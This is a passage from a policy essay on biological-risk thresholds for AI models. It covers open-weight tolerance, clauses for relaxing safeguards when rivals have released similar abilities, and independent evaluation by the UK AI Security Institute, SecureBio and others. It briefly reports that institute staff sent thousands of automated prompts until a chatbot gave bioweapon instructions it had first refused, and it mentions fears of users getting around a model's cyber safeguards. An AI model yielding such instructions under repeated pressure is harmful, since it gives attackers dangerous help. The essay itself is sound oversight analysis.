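| Open weights | 300 | About 1.17 |

The same model would be within the tolerance in one form and six times over it in the other. Most open models could still meet such a rule if they added little to an attacker's chances. Developers would have to check this by testing each model after removing its safeguards and training it further on biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

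Safeguards that survive tampering would let regulators relax the stricter threshold. Researchers have made some progress toward building them, but Guerra doubts they will ever fully succeed. She adds that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, so policy should not assume that any single protection will hold.

### When a rival has already released the ability

Some company frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has released a model with a similar ability but without similar safeguards. OpenAI assesses "marginal risk", which takes other developers' behaviour into account. Google DeepMind's framework notes that its safeguards protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

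The case for such a clause is that a safeguard doesn't stop attackers who can get the same help from a less careful company. It would still obstruct legitimate users, and it might push them towards that company. A developer that held back alone could also lose the influence and revenue that let it set an example.

The opposing argument is that companies can jointly cause harm that none of them causes alone. Suppose either of two models would add 200 expected deaths a year without filters, and attackers can use either one equally well, so having both adds no more deaths than having one. If neither has a filter, adding one to only one model saves nobody, because attackers can switch to the other. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while the two models together add 200 expected deaths a year. Only an agreement or a regulator can get both companies to add filters.

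These clauses also depend on judgements that favour the company making them. A rival's model may match the company's own on a written test but be worse at troubleshooting, more likely to refuse, or available to fewer people. Anterola and colleagues warn that outsiders already struggle to verify differences between thresholds, which puts pressure on stricter companies to match the weakest thresholds.

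An open release makes the problem permanent, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have copied. If a rival withdraws a closed model, a company can restore its safeguards. One open model with a dangerous ability could trigger the clause for every company whose policy includes it, with no obvious way to reverse the effect. RAND found that open models are close to the frontier, so this could happen soon.

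Early proposals for company thresholds attached duties to this kind of exception. According to Painter, a developer could continue past its own limit if it believed the world already faced an intolerable risk and stopping would make matters worse. It would then have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was real and immediate. It might also demonstrate the dangerous ability to officials. Painter wanted companies to spell out these duties because it was unclear what counted as arguing for intervention.

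A clause with those duties is much easier to defend than a right to relax without them. It would be even more reliable if an outside evaluator had to confirm that the rival's model gave equivalent help with biology, and if the exception ended when the rival fixed the problem. The exception should cover only abilities that the rival's model already provides. For example, a rival's model that helps novices make known weapons would not justify releasing one that helps experts design new weapons.

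### Who checks the developer?

Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the UK's AI Security Institute, said in an interview that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express). The institute has about 100 employees and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In one exercise, its staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making a biological weapon, which it had at first refused to do.

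The institute shares such results with the developers, who decide what to fix. It cannot block a release, even if it finds a problem. It has £360 million in government backing, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, will receive about $10 million this year. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap is large. In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for the institute.

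The same announcement included a new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The text mentions no role for it in testing models before release. In RAND's terms, the lab would strengthen early warning and response, which could eventually affect how much capability is tolerable.

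The government will provide £100 million for the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly in computing, model credits and technical support. This arrangement makes sense for research with the companies' models, but it would be a poor basis for judging the companies, because the lab would depend on them for most of its resources. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but it would still need separate funding for any future role in checking models.

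Private and non-profit evaluators already do some of this work. Developers hire specialists such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. RAND's *Canary*, a philanthropically funded joint project with METR, is developing methods for testing models before release. Access still varies between developers, and the company being tested often decides what the evaluators may examine.

SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted models for testing and fixed the problems it found would get some protection from legal liability. SecureBio also proposes standard tests, so that scores can be compared across models, and a national rule that unverified users should not get access to advanced biological abilities by default. SecureBio does this kind of testing itself and would benefit from the requirement.

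Government purchasing gives officials leverage without a new licensing system, but a company could avoid the tests by not selling to the government. If developers could choose an easy test, they would gain liability protection without providing much evidence of safety. Standard tests would therefore have to come first and stay hard enough to separate strong models from weaker ones. Virginia has begun studying a milder version, in which developers would volunteer for outside verification and receive a seal of approval.

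Even a well-funded evaluator can test only parts of the path to an attack, so someone has to decide whether its evidence means a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio leaves open who should make that decision.

The US government has already faced a similar decision without an established process. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards and use its cyberattack abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to bring it back. A law could instead specify which body decides, what evidence it must consider and how quickly a developer can appeal, while still allowing a short emergency suspension.
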